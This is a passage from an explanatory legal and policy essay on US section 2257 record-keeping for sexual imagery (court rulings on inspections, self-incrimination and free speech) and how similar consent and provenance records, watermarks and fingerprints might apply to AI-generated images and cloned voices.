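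The Third Circuit, the appeals court above Baylson, applied *Patel* to pornography in June 2016. Judge Smith wrote that producers were not closely regulated either, since they need no license and an artist can make a covered image without the government knowing. The government could not cite the inspection rules themselves as proof of close regulation, because that would let it remove an industry's privacy by ordering inspections. The FBI's inactivity also counted against the government, since officials regularly inspect closely regulated industries and nobody had inspected this one since 2007.

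Smith added that surprise was unnecessary even if the category applied. A mine owner could fix a hazard for the day and a gun dealer could hide stolen stock, so inspectors have to surprise them. But a producer cannot invent years of cross-referenced files overnight, and destroying them would be a further crime. Both FBI supervisors had more or less conceded this at trial. Their team gave notice before nearly a third of its visits, for practical reasons such as finding out where the records were, and saw no sign that anyone had used the notice to forge files.

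The court declared the inspection provisions unconstitutional on their face, meaning for everyone and not only for the people who had sued. It did not decide which kind of warrant inspectors would need. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause to suspect a particular person. An administrative warrant requires only that a judge or similar official confirm that the inspection follows a neutral plan, and a random draw from a list would presumably qualify. If inspectors needed probable cause, routine inspection would be impossible, because they could visit only producers they already suspected.

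The Free Speech Coalition tells its members that the ruling requires agents to have probable cause, but the Department of Justice (2016) told Congress that it could resume inspections with administrative warrants and was preparing new regulations. The coalition's advice goes further than the ruling, which did not settle whether agents need probable cause. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Sessions* (2018), Judge Baylson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania permanently barred the government from enforcing the existing inspection provisions, including the one that made it a crime to refuse an inspection.

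Almost every producer still has to keep the records, as the Department of Justice told Congress in 2021, but inspectors currently have no right to walk in and ask for them.

### Can the records convict the person who keeps them?

A producer who honestly records that a performer was 17, as the law requires, creates evidence of their own crime. Since 2003, prosecutors have been allowed to use such records in child exploitation cases. Two Supreme Court cases define how far the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination covers records that the law requires.

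In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a produce wholesaler objected when prosecutors used sales records that he had to keep under wartime price controls. The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover records that the law requires as part of regulating a lawful business. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), federal law required a gambler to register and pay a tax on his occupation, when gambling was a crime almost everywhere and the tax authorities passed the names to prosecutors. The Court held that he could refuse. Businesses customarily keep records like the wholesaler's, while the gambling rules targeted people whom the government already suspected of crime.

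Section 2257 looks more like the first case. Filming adults is lawful, and Jeffrey Douglas, an industry lawyer, testified before Baylson that producers had universally used signed releases with some statement of age before the law. Baylson dismissed the Fifth Amendment claim in 2010, before the trial, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2012.

The same distinction matters for AI. A company that runs an image generator could hardly object to keeping logs, since corporations cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination and its customers cannot claim it over the company's files. But a rule that made an individual running a model on a home computer record every sexual image he generated of a real person without her agreement would require him to list his own possible offenses. Like the gambler, he would have a much better claim to the privilege.

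### The card companies as inspectors

Payment-card networks have since imposed record-keeping duties of their own. In December 2020 Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on Pornhub, after a *New York Times* column described videos of abused children on the site. Mastercard then wrote rules for adult sites in general, which took effect in October 2021. The bank that handles a site's card payments must ensure that the site verifies the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads its material. The site must keep written consent from the people shown, covering both filming and publication. It must also review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days.

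These rules require a consent record in addition to what section 2257 requires. They also apply to platforms that publish other people's videos, a type of business that Joyner's team never inspected. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a bank needs no warrant to demand the files. A bank can also cut off a site's income without proving anything in court, and the site has no judge to appeal to if the bank is wrong.

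Mastercard's rules were designed for people who have been filmed. Read literally, a requirement for documents from everyone shown would also block a generated nude of a real woman unless she knew about the picture and agreed to it. A wholly invented person has no documents, so a bank would need a separate rule for those images, probably one about how the site knows that nobody real is shown.

The Free Speech Coalition describes a similar commercial pressure to comply with section 2257. It advises producers to continue keeping records even though the risk of prosecution is low, partly because anyone who buys or licenses a film library will want to see them.

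### Who would inspect the records of an AI company?

An AI regulator could get records more easily than Joyner did, because the businesses that run large image generators are fewer and easier to find than 1,200 film companies, and their records are digital. Joyner preferred digital files, and one producer satisfied the FBI by emailing all the records from overseas. An agency could send a written demand for the records behind a sample of outputs and give the company a few days to challenge the demand before a neutral official. That would answer the complaint in *Patel*, and inspectors would not need to enter a building.

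Sampling would be harder with AI-generated content. Joyner's inspectors began with a film they had bought and worked back to the file, so a producer could not choose which records they saw. An inspector who began with an AI company's own logs would see only what the company had logged. To copy the FBI's method, the inspector would have to start with images found in circulation or reported by victims, and identify which service made each one. Images made on private computers would escape inspection, much as home videos did.

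One inspection every 45 years is too rare to catch many violations, though it may still prompt a company to put its records in order. A team the size of the FBI's could inspect each of a few dozen large services once a year, but its members would need to understand the systems well enough to notice missing log entries.

If a legislature also wanted surprise inspections, it would have to argue that AI companies are closely regulated, even though they have no long history of licenses and inspections. Smith's opinion leaves one possible argument. He noted that courts might accept warrantless inspection of a new and dangerous industry, as the Supreme Court had suggested for nuclear power, but he rejected the comparison for pornography because pornography was not new. Image generation is new, but the government would still have to show that surprise was necessary, which would depend on whether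 a company could alter its logs between the demand and the visit. A database may be easier to fake in a day than a paper archive of driver's licenses, so the case for surprise could be stronger for AI than it was for film. That case would be weaker if companies had to store their logs in a form they could not later change.

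## How did courts weigh the law against free speech?

Producers used the Fourth Amendment to stop the FBI's surprise inspections, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to challenge the duty to keep records at all. Sexually explicit pictures of adults are protected speech in the United States unless they are obscene, and section 2257 bans none of them. Judges had to decide how much record-keeping the government may require of people who make protected pictures.

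Trial judges blocked the law in 1989 and 1992, and appeals courts upheld nearly all of it in 1994 and 2009. In 2020 the Third Circuit exempted ten plaintiffs and left the law in force for everyone else. The legal test changed more over those years than the facts about pornography did.

### How paperwork burdens speech

The most obvious burden is expense, since producers have to copy ID cards, index names and print labels. A small producer may decide that a picture is not worth the work.

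For some people the loss of anonymity matters more. Connection Distributing publishes magazines in which swingers, people who share sexual partners with other couples, advertise to meet others. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Connection Distributing Co. v. Holder* (2009), 85 to 90 percent of the advertisers did not show their faces. Section 2257 required each of them to give the magazine a copy of a photo ID, which the government could ask to see. A couple who joined the lawsuit as Jane and John Doe said they wanted to advertise but had not, because they feared the government would learn who they were.

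A law has a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because speaking has become risky. The effect is hard to measure because pictures that are never published don't lead to prosecutions. Connection offered its accounts as evidence. They showed that between 1991 and 2004 its yearly advertising revenue fell from about $44,600 to $8,000, and its magazine sales from about $976,000 to $386,000. But personal ads were moving online in those years, and the company's own expert accepted that this might explain the decline. The figures therefore don't show how much of the decline, if any, the law caused.

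### Two tests, and a law that fits neither neatly

Courts apply one of two tests to a law that burdens speech. They apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that are neutral about what people say, which must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, and judges start by presuming it unconstitutional.

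Judges disagreed about whether Section 2257 regulates speech based on its content. Those who started from the wording called it content-based, because whether it applies to a photograph depends on what the photograph shows. Others started from the law's purpose and called it neutral, because Congress wanted to catch people who film children and did not object to the ideas in adult pornography.

Everyone agreed that protecting children from sexual exploitation was a good enough reason to legislate. The argument was always about whether the law fit that purpose, since it required a photographer to prove the age of even a performer who was obviously 50.

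### The first rulings, 1989 to 1994

In 1989 Judge Revercomb held that the record-keeping duties violated the First Amendment, and he also struck down the presumption about missing records. He doubted that the duties would do much to curb child pornography, and the Justice Department partly conceded his point about the burden on publishers. An appeals court vacated the ruling after Congress rewrote the law.

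Judge Sporkin considered the new version in 1992 and objected that it covered performers of sixteen, twenty-five, forty and sixty alike. He blocked it for images of adults if the producer had taken proper care to establish that the performers were over 18, but left it in force for images of minors, which were already illegal to make.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. Reno* (1994) reversed most of that ruling by two votes to one. Judge Buckley compared section 2257 to a zoning rule from the city of Renton that the Supreme Court had upheld in 1986. The rule kept adult cinemas away from homes, churches and schools, and the justices treated it as content-neutral because the city was worried about crime and property values rather than the films. Buckley thought Congress was likewise concerned with how producers made the pictures rather than what they showed, so he applied intermediate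 scrutiny. He read that test generously, requiring a substantial part of the burden to further the government's aim but not requiring Congress to choose the least restrictive option.

Buckley answered that exempting performers who are plainly adults, such as the 50-year-old, would defeat the scheme. "The entire point of the Act is to prevent subjective determinations of age," he wrote. He noted that employers must check every new worker's right to work, even when the worker is plainly a citizen. He also thought the duty mattered most for secondary producers, the publishers who never meet the performer, because without a file to inspect they could always claim an honest mistake.

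Buckley reasoned that the much-criticized index of aliases could help expose forged documents. Suppose a woman appears under two different stage names in 1990 and 1991 and under her own name in 1992, and all three files give her age as 18. At least two of the documents must be forgeries, and she was probably under age in the first two films. An investigator would notice the discrepancy only if the index connected the three names.

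The court narrowed the regulations. It set aside the rule that producers keep records for as long as they stay in business, possibly forever, and limited the period to five years until the department wrote a replacement. It exempted printers, film processors and video duplicators who return the work to the producer, and it ruled that shops did not have to keep the labels up to date. It also accepted the government's assurance that producers need only ask performers about other names they had used, and need not hire a detective to check.

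Buckley left two problems for later lawsuits based on concrete facts. He agreed that the law might go too far if the government applied it to "an illustrated sex manual for the elderly," but nobody in the case had published one. He also saw a serious difficulty for appropriation artists, who build new works out of other people's photographs and may have no way to find the original model.

Judge Reynolds dissented. He thought a law directed at one type of expression could hardly be neutral. He also called it a questionable deterrent, because prosecutors could not use the records in a child pornography case. Congress allowed that use in 2003, which removed that objection but gave performers and publishers a new reason to worry about what the records might reveal.

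### The publisher who never met the model

The next case involved free speech only indirectly. Sundance Associates published five magazines of personal announcements. Most of the announcements included explicit photographs that readers had taken and mailed in. Sundance had no part in making the pictures, but the Justice Department's regulations treated it as a secondary producer.

In *Sundance Associates, Inc. v. Reno* (1998), the Tenth Circuit ruled for the publisher based on the wording of the statute. Congress's 1990 definition of producing excluded anyone who had no part in hiring or managing the performers or arranging for them to appear. The regulations repeated this exclusion but did not apply it to anyone who already counted as a primary or secondary producer, so it excluded nobody. The government argued that Congress had meant the statute's wording to widen the law. Judge Brorby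 replied that this reading led toward Alice's Wonderland, where words could mean anything.

The government also warned that it could not enforce the law properly if it reached only people who dealt with performers. Brorby replied that this was a matter for Congress. He wondered in a footnote whether Congress had deliberately kept the definition narrow because one version of the law had already failed in court. In 2006, Congress extended the duties to people who publish or post other people's images, apparently in response to *Sundance*, according to the Sixth Circuit. The *Sundance* court had never said whether the Constitution would permit the wider rule, which left that question to other courts.

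### Eleven judges to six

Connection Distributing sued over the law in 1995, and its case went four times to the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio. In 1998 a three-judge panel refused to block the law. In 2007 a different panel struck it down entirely because, read literally, it covered a husband and wife who filmed themselves at home and showed the film to nobody. The company had never raised that argument. The full court reheard the case and upheld the law in February 2009 by eleven votes to six.

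Judge Sutton, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny for much the same reasons as Buckley. He gave the anonymity argument little weight because Connection already required advertisers to supply their names and addresses. He could not see why proof of age would deter people who trusted the magazine with that information and with nude photographs. He thought advertisers had no more reason than any taxpayer to complain about disclosing information to the government.

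The company proposed that it check identity only when a person looked younger than some cutoff age. Sutton thought its own magazines showed why that would fail. Many of the photographs showed only a body part, the editors had no training in judging age, and they had accepted some advertisements describing people younger than the magazine's own minimum of 21. These are good reasons to reject the proposal for a magazine full of cropped photographs, but they do not explain why the law should cover a recognizable 50-year-old. Sutton largely conceded this when he said that Judge Moore, who dissented, had made a convincing case that the law would be hard to defend if the government applied it to a magazine showing only readily identifiable mature adults.

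He then turned to the couple at home. A plaintiff can challenge a law as applied to them, or on its face, arguing that nobody should have to obey it. In free-speech cases, a court may strike down a whole law if it suppresses a substantial amount of lawful speech compared with its legitimate uses. Sutton assumed that the law covered the couple and that this would be unconstitutional. Even so, he found no evidence of how many couples it affected, and the government said it had never enforced the law against such couples and never would. Worried couples could sue anonymously.

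Four of the six dissenters wrote opinions, and they attacked different parts of this reasoning.

- **Kennedy**, whom all the others joined, argued that the text of a criminal law matters more than a prosecutor's promise, since attorneys general come and go. Couples who stop filming because they are afraid will never appear in any enforcement record. She also noted that the majority's evidence about young performers came from the 1980s, before digital cameras let millions of adults make such pictures themselves.
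- **Moore** thought strict scrutiny should apply, though in her view the law failed the milder test too. She pointed to tobacco sales, where clerks ask for identification from anyone who looks under 26 although the legal age was then 18. Congress could do the same for pornography, and could require identification whenever a picture left out the face.
- **Clay** had written the 1998 opinion in the government's favor. He changed his mind because of Connection's falling revenue and the 2003 amendment that let prosecutors use the records.
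- **White** was reluctant to strike down a whole statute because of a hypothetical couple. She was persuaded by a single website carrying more than 13 million sexual personal ads. In the sample that the parties examined, more than 94 percent involved adults over 21.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. Kinsley (2015) later took up the dissenters' worry in the law review article *First Amendment Sexual Privacy*, arguing that section 2257 threatened to criminalize explicit messages between consenting adults. The Justice Department reads the law as covering only pornography meant for sale or trade, but Sutton himself doubted that the text supports that reading.

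### How a town's sign code changed the test

The Free Speech Coalition and eleven other plaintiffs filed a new challenge in Philadelphia in 2009, and for six years it went much like the others. Judge Baylson dismissed their free-speech claims in 2010. The Third Circuit agreed in 2012 that intermediate scrutiny applied, but let the plaintiffs gather evidence about how well the law fitted its purpose. Baylson upheld the law after an eight-day trial in 2013. The Third Circuit affirmed in 2015, reasoning that producers who already kept records on young performers would face little extra burden in adding older ones.

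Weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. The Arizona town had set different limits for outdoor signs depending on the kind of message they carried. The justices held that a law whose wording distinguishes speech by content must face strict scrutiny, even if the government's motive is innocent.

This undercut the reasoning of every appeals court that had upheld section 2257 against a free-speech challenge, because they had all relied on Congress's good motive. The plaintiffs asked the Third Circuit to reconsider, and in 2016 it withdrew its 2015 ruling. It held that the statutes were content-based on their face because they apply only to pictures of actual or simulated sexual conduct, and it sent the case back to Baylson for strict scrutiny. Baylson had already heard the witnesses, but the government now had to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

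In 2018 Baylson ruled that the government could still require primary producers to check ages, but that the record-keeping and labeling duties were unconstitutional. He also ruled that secondary producers did not have to check ages. He barred the government from enforcing the invalid duties against anyone in the country, and both sides appealed.

### What the Third Circuit decided in 2020

The plaintiffs proposed a less restrictive rule that would impose the duties only when a performer might reasonably appear to be a child. The government had largely conceded the point, telling Baylson that adults up to the age of 30 could realistically be confused with children, and that it had never claimed anyone could mistake a clearly visible mature adult for a child. Its expert on puberty, Francis Biro, had testified that the vast majority of people aged 30 or over could not pass for minors.

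The government had also argued that if the law failed strict scrutiny, judges should invalidate it only for clearly mature adults, because the scheme would still achieve its core goals without their records. This was a reasonable way to save the rest of the law, but in making the argument the government came close to admitting that those records were unnecessary.

The court then looked at whom the plaintiffs actually filmed. Chagares gave these figures from the trial record, rounded here to whole numbers:

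| Plaintiff | Work | Performers aged 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| David Steinberg | Photographer | 76% |
| Sinclair Institute | Sex-education company | 66% |
| Marie Levine (Nina Hartley) | Performer, educator and producer | 60% |
| Betty Dodson and Carlin Ross | Sex educators | 55% |
| Barbara Nitke | Photographer | 53% |
| Dave Levingston | Photographer | 40% |

Most of the people in a live-streamed show by another plaintiff, sexologist Carol Queen, were in their thirties and forties. There were no figures on performers' ages for photographer Barbara Alper or journalist Thomas Hymes. Their claims still succeeded because strict scrutiny required the government to show that the less restrictive alternative would not work. The government had also conceded that none of the plaintiffs generally catered to the market for young-looking performers.

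The government returned to the argument that had won in 2015, that keeping records on older performers adds little work once the filing system exists. Chagares rejected it because records about performers who are clearly adults do not protect children, and Congress has to use a less restrictive rule if one would achieve the government's purpose. The age checks, records and labels were therefore all unconstitutional as applied to the ten plaintiffs.

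Levingston's case shows how demanding this test is. Sixty percent of his models were under 30, and the government could plausibly want proof of their ages. The law still failed as applied to him because it also covered the 40 percent who were 30 or older. The ruling seems to free him from keeping records on any of his models, although the court's reasoning applies only to the older ones.

The plaintiffs lost on several other points:

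- **Criminal penalties.** They argued that Congress should have used administrative sanctions instead of prison. The court held that the kind of penalty is for the legislature to choose, because the duty restricts speech to the same extent whatever the punishment. It added that the government cannot punish anyone for breaking a duty that is itself unconstitutional.
- **The trade associations.** The Free Speech Coalition and the American Society of Media Photographers could not win exemptions for their members. What counts as least restrictive depends on whom each producer films, and the coalition alone had about 800 members in varied lines of work.
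- **The law as a whole.** The judges accepted that the law was invalid for producers who show only obvious adults and for private exchanges between adults, but found these uses small beside its legitimate ones.
- **The nationwide order.** The court threw out Baylson's injunction and limited relief to the ten.

The government had extensive but crude evidence of the law's legitimate reach. Its expert, Gail Dines, counted 17.97 million pages on the three most popular pornography sites with words clearly related to young adults, 34.2 percent of the sites' pages. Such words are weak evidence of a performer's real age, but the court thought the count understated the true total. More importantly, the plaintiffs had to prove that the law's overreach was substantial, and they brought little evidence of its scale. For example, they never showed how many businesses only republish other people's images.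 The court could therefore assume, without deciding, that the law was unconstitutional for secondary producers and still leave it standing.

### What the government can still enforce

The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. In March 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) told Congress that the ruling was largely favorable, had extremely limited practical effect and did not hinder enforcement of the statutes against the commercial pornography industry.

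Every producer except the ten therefore still has to check identity cards, keep records and label each copy, and failing to do so is still a crime. These producers include film studios, subscription websites, sites that post other people's pictures, and members of the two associations that sued.

A photographer who works only with models over 40 has no exemption either, unless he is one of the ten. In the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, he would have a strong case, but he would have to sue or raise the point as a defense if prosecuted. His prospects are less certain elsewhere. The 1994 and 2009 rulings still stand in Washington, D.C., and the Sixth Circuit, although *Reed* rejected the reasoning behind their choice of test. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on age checks for visitors to pornography sites, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, has made it harder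 to predict which test a court would choose.

### Drafting around the doubtful cases

A record-keeping duty is safest from free-speech challenges when it covers only images whose lawfulness is in real doubt. In 2020 the judges accepted the purpose of checking the ages of young-looking performers. They objected to requiring records for performers who were clearly adults, and the government could not explain what those records achieved.

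Under a narrower duty, somebody has to decide which images are doubtful, which is the problem Congress wanted to avoid in 1988. The court cases suggest ways to manage this. A legislature can set the cutoff well above the legal line, as the government did when it offered a cutoff of age 30 for a law about people under 18. It can also require a record whenever the image hides the relevant fact, which was Moore's solution for photographs without faces. Some producers will still misjudge borderline cases, so making every missing record a felony would be harsher under a narrower duty than under a rule that treats everyone alike.

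Section 2257 survived as a whole because the judges believed that most of the pictures it covered were of young-looking people. If a law made AI companies keep a consent record for every image of a person, including cartoons and invented faces in advertisements, most of the records would concern clearly lawful images. A court could then more easily strike down the whole law instead of excusing a few plaintiffs. A duty limited to realistic sexual images of identifiable people would be much closer to the part of section 2257 that the judges were willing to uphold.

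## What would a record of an AI-generated image contain?

A section 2257 file proves a performer's age. A generated image has no performer, so its record would have to document something else, even if the record-keeping duty covered only realistic sexual images of identifiable people.

A record could be meant to show that the depicted person agreed to the image, that the image shows no real person, or that a particular model made it on a particular date. A generation service can prove the model and date easily and consent with some effort, but it can almost never prove that the image shows no real person.

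### Which facts can a service prove?

The service's log is good evidence of which model made the image and when. California already requires large services to put these details into their images, video and audio. The hidden data must include, as far as feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *AB 2713* (2026).

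Such a record could spare police a search for a child who does not exist, but it could also mislead them. The committee notes that anyone can feed a genuine picture into a generator and get it back unchanged except for the generator's mark. An abuser could use this to pass off a real photograph as AI-generated. If the record held codes computed from both the upload and the output, a near match between them would reveal the deception.

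Consent is harder to document because the evidence has to come from outside the service and must show that the person who agreed is the person in the picture. A former boyfriend could supply both a scan of a woman's license and a typed "yes." A live selfie would be much harder to fake if software compared it with the license and the uploaded photograph. Any consent system, including the one already in Utah law, works only if the person in the picture is the one who answers.

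The claim that an image shows no real person is the hardest to prove because it has to hold for everyone alive. A service can show that the customer uploaded no photograph and typed no name, but the customer could still have described a classmate, or the model could have reproduced a face from its training data. The test in European law is also resemblance rather than origin. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI labels on social media, quotes the EU's Digital Services Act, which refers to content that "appreciably resembles existing persons". Read literally, that could include an invented face that happens to look like a real person.

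Searching a database of faces would not establish whether a generated face depicts a real person. Suppose a service compared each generated face with photographs of 100 million people, using software that wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons. Every invented face would match about ten real people on average. A smaller database would produce fewer false matches, but finding no match in it would also prove less. A record can therefore support only a weaker statement, such as that the user uploaded no photograph and included no name in the request.

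### One request, step by step

Suppose an adult performer has licensed her likeness to a generation service. A customer uploads her photograph and asks for an explicit scene.

1. **Request.** The service notes the time and the customer's account, and computes codes that identify the uploaded photograph.
2. **Coverage check.** Software examines the text and the photograph and predicts whether the result will be a covered output, here a realistic sexual image of a real person. If it would show a child, the service refuses.
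3. **Identification.** The customer states who is in the photograph, and the service compares the face with the one that this person supplied when she registered. If she has never registered, the request stops here.
4. **Consent.** The service contacts the performer directly, without going through the customer. She agrees to this scene, or the service confirms that it falls within limits she has already set.
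5. **Generation.** The model makes the image, and the software checks it again, because a harmless request can produce an explicit picture.
6. **Marking and storage.** The service adds an invisible watermark, computes codes for the finished image and writes the record.
7. **Label.** The service attaches signed information about the image's origin, including an identifier that leads to the record, and releases the file.

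Step 3 avoids the impossible search by making one comparison with a known face instead of 100 million with strangers. YouTube similarly relies on volunteers. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, people can upload photographs of themselves to a tool that looks for deepfakes of them, then ask for deletion. In a case like the ClothOff lawsuit, the request would fail at step 3 because the 16-year-old had never registered anywhere. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home goes through none of these steps.

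The order within step 6 matters because adding a watermark can change the code used to identify an image. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested ways of tracing a copy back to its source. Watermarking changed one standard identifying code so much that 62 percent of the marked images no longer matched their originals. A service that computed this code before adding the watermark would fail to match many of its images to their records.

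### The fields of one record

The estimates below assume that the service stores each record as plain text.

| Field | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A unique record number, the date and the time | 60 |
| Account | The service's own number for the customer | 40 |
| Model | Provider, model name and version | 80 |
| Coverage decision | Category, the software's score and its version | 100 |
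| Reference photograph | One code for the exact file, one for similar pictures | 128 |
| Output | The same two codes for the finished image | 128 |
| Consent record | A coded reference to the person, what she agreed to, how and when the service checked her identity, her signature | 600 |
| Provenance identifier | The numbers carried by the label and the watermark | 100 |
| Seal | The service's signature and a link to the previous record | 200 |
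| Field names and punctuation | | 500 |

The record totals about 1,900 bytes. Its seal makes later changes detectable. The score in the coverage decision lets an inspector tell whether a service's software made a mistake or was never run.

Section 2257 requires a copy of the image itself. This record leaves it out because a library of explicit images linked to real, identified people would be very attractive to thieves. But without the image, an inspector who picks a record at random cannot check whether the service classified it correctly.

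The account number and the consent record should stay with the service, and only the identifier should travel with the file. In *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI*, Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023) draw on their work at WITNESS, a human rights organization, to argue that the public needs to know how an item was made but should not learn who made it. Similarly, the data that California requires large platforms to display must not be reasonably traceable to a particular user. Keeping those records with the service would improve on section 2257, which gives each new publisher the performer's legal name.

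The service would still hold sensitive data. Spivack (2024) warns in *Synthetic Content* that authentication can require companies to keep personal data indefinitely, so the record-keeping duty would need a time limit, like the seven years in the pornography rules.

### From a picture back to its record

A victim or a police officer usually has a picture and needs to find the record for it. Section 2257 solves this by requiring the material to carry the address where its records are kept. For AI-generated images, three things could replace that address.

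**Signed metadata** is a description that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a signed set of statements about an item's origin, edits and any use of AI. The service signs each manifest with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public certificate to check whether someone has altered the statements.

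According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard's only two security claims are that software can detect tampering with the statements and changes to certain parts of the file. A service that recorded a false consent would still get a valid signature. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

A screenshot or re-saved copy also loses the manifest. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled 61 percent of the items that carried standard provenance signals, and often removed those signals after the upload. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about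 a third and Instagram 15 of 105. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, platforms labeled 169 of 516 posts.

These audits test the whole chain from generator to platform, so they don't show how often a platform destroyed a manifest. Some files may never have had one, because Meta did not seem to attach C2PA data to its own generator's output. Results could be much better when the generator did attach it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything Indicator had made with OpenAI's models.

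**Watermarks** are patterns that a service hides in the picture or sound itself, so they can survive when the metadata does not. They carry little information, often just an identifier. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available watermarks on 85 images. They work for a company that sells provenance software but did not develop the methods they tested. The better watermarks kept at least 95 percent of their data after ordinary compression. When the researchers cropped images to the central quarter, the data recovered from two widely used types, TrustMark and Video Seal, was no more accurate than chance, while WAM kept 96 percent of its data.

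**Fingerprints** are codes that software computes from the content and looks up in a registry. An exact code changes completely if one pixel changes, while a perceptual code changes little if the picture still looks similar. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file because it isn't stored there, but edits can still prevent a match. When images were cropped to 70 percent of each side, PDQ, a code from Meta that companies use to share lists of known images, never ranked the right original first. A code from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, did so 91 percent of the time.

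Kazempourradi and colleagues also put watermarked files through dozens of edits, one kind at a time, and recorded how often each method still succeeded:

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 64% | 92% |

Checking the video watermark was easier because the software only had to confirm an identifier it already expected. For images, both methods failed after large crops, after rotations of 15 degrees or more, and when the picture was only part of a screenshot. Pictures shared through group chats often go through several of these changes. According to *PREEMPT* (2026), researchers mostly test one edit at a time, so losses in practice are probably higher.

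A determined person can remove an image's watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cites methods that do this almost perfectly with little visible damage.

### How often would a picture lead to the wrong record?

Losing a picture's record protects a wrongdoer, but a false match could lead to an innocent customer being accused. The risk of a false match depends heavily on how the software checks for a watermark. TrustMark's detector reported a watermark on 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked images, depending on the version, but checking the same images against the specific identifier expected produced no false matches. Software that finds an identifier should therefore look it up and compare the record before anyone acts on it.

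When a registry identifies images by fingerprint, false matches become more common as it grows. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their threshold so that two unrelated images would match about once in ten million comparisons. In a registry of 98,985 images, that meant roughly one false match per hundred unrelated pictures checked. In a registry of ten million, it would mean about one for every unrelated picture. A service producing sexualized images at the rate estimated for Grok last winter would log ten million in about five weeks. At that size, keeping false matches to one per hundred pictures would require an error rate of one in a billion, which was lower than the researchers could measure.

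Someone could also cause a false match on purpose. In the study, changing unrelated pictures by at most four brightness levels out of 256, which is very hard to see, made 87 percent of them match a chosen target under one of the strongest fingerprints. PDQ was much harder to fool this way, although it recognized fewer edited copies. Fingerprints can also reveal what the original image looked like. A trained model rebuilt small, recognizable thumbnails from some of the unprotected codes, which would be a serious problem if the originals were nudes. Mixing a secret key into the code prevented this in the test, unless the attacker had the key.

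Young and colleagues recommend linking a signed manifest to a watermark, so that if someone strips the manifest, it can be recovered through the watermark. They would leave fingerprint matches to human investigators. That seems right for a record-keeping law too, because a confirmed identifier can lead straight to a file, while a fingerprint match is only a reason to compare the pictures.

### Who decides that an image is covered?

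Unlike a film producer, a generation service would have to rely on software to determine whether an image is sexual, whether it looks real, and whether it shows an identifiable person.

Small error rates matter a lot when covered images are rare. Suppose a service makes ten million images a day and one in a thousand is covered. Its software catches 95 percent of the covered images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,500 images, miss 500, and wrongly flag 99,900. More than nine in ten consent demands would go to people making lawful pictures that need no consent record, such as swimwear ads and medical drawings.

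The 95 and 1 percent are assumptions, and a maker's advertised figures may not hold up in use. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in watermark detectors, which have a simpler task. Makers often set a detector's threshold on a sample of ordinary content, and the promised error rate holds only if later content resembles that sample. Detectors with an advertised false-alarm rate of 1 percent could have an actual rate above 40 percent in the worst cases, on material such as computer code or screenshots of web pages. A classifier for sexual images has the same weakness in principle. If its makers tested it on photographs, the same accuracy can't be assumed for anime or paintings.

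Social networks give some idea of how many items go unflagged in practice. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts annotate 500 posts on topics such as elections and public health. The platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the posts the experts judged to be deepfakes, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. That is a poor result for four of the largest companies in the business, although they were deciding whether to label a post, not whether it was sexual, and may have left some labels off by choice.

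Logging is easier than obtaining consent, so one remedy is to log the model, the time and the codes for every realistic image of a person, and use the classifier only to decide when to demand consent. If the classifier missed an image, only the consent record would be missing. But the service would hold much more data about lawful customers, which worries Spivack and would probably bother a court as well.

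### A cloned voice

A voice-cloning service also starts with a reference, usually a short recording, and raises the same consent question. The speaker could prove she is present by reading a randomly chosen sentence aloud, and software would compare her voice with the recording. But a customer may use a cloned voice for thousands of clips. Audiobooks would be impractical if the speaker had to approve each clip, so she would have to agree to a type of use. The service would then need to keep one consent record per voice and a short entry per clip. Each entry would include the words spoken, since they are needed to distinguish an audiobook chapter from a ransom demand.

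Audio is harder to trace than images. AudioSeal, the best-balanced audio watermark in the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, can encode only 65,536 different identifiers, far fewer than a busy service would need. Two of the 200 recordings in their registry received the same identifier. After conversion to telephone quality, the standard version kept 99.9 percent of its data, but the streaming version's data could be read no better than chance. Changes in pitch or speed defeated both the watermark and the main fingerprint. A grandmother who gets a scam call asking for bail money usually has no recording to trace.

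### Text

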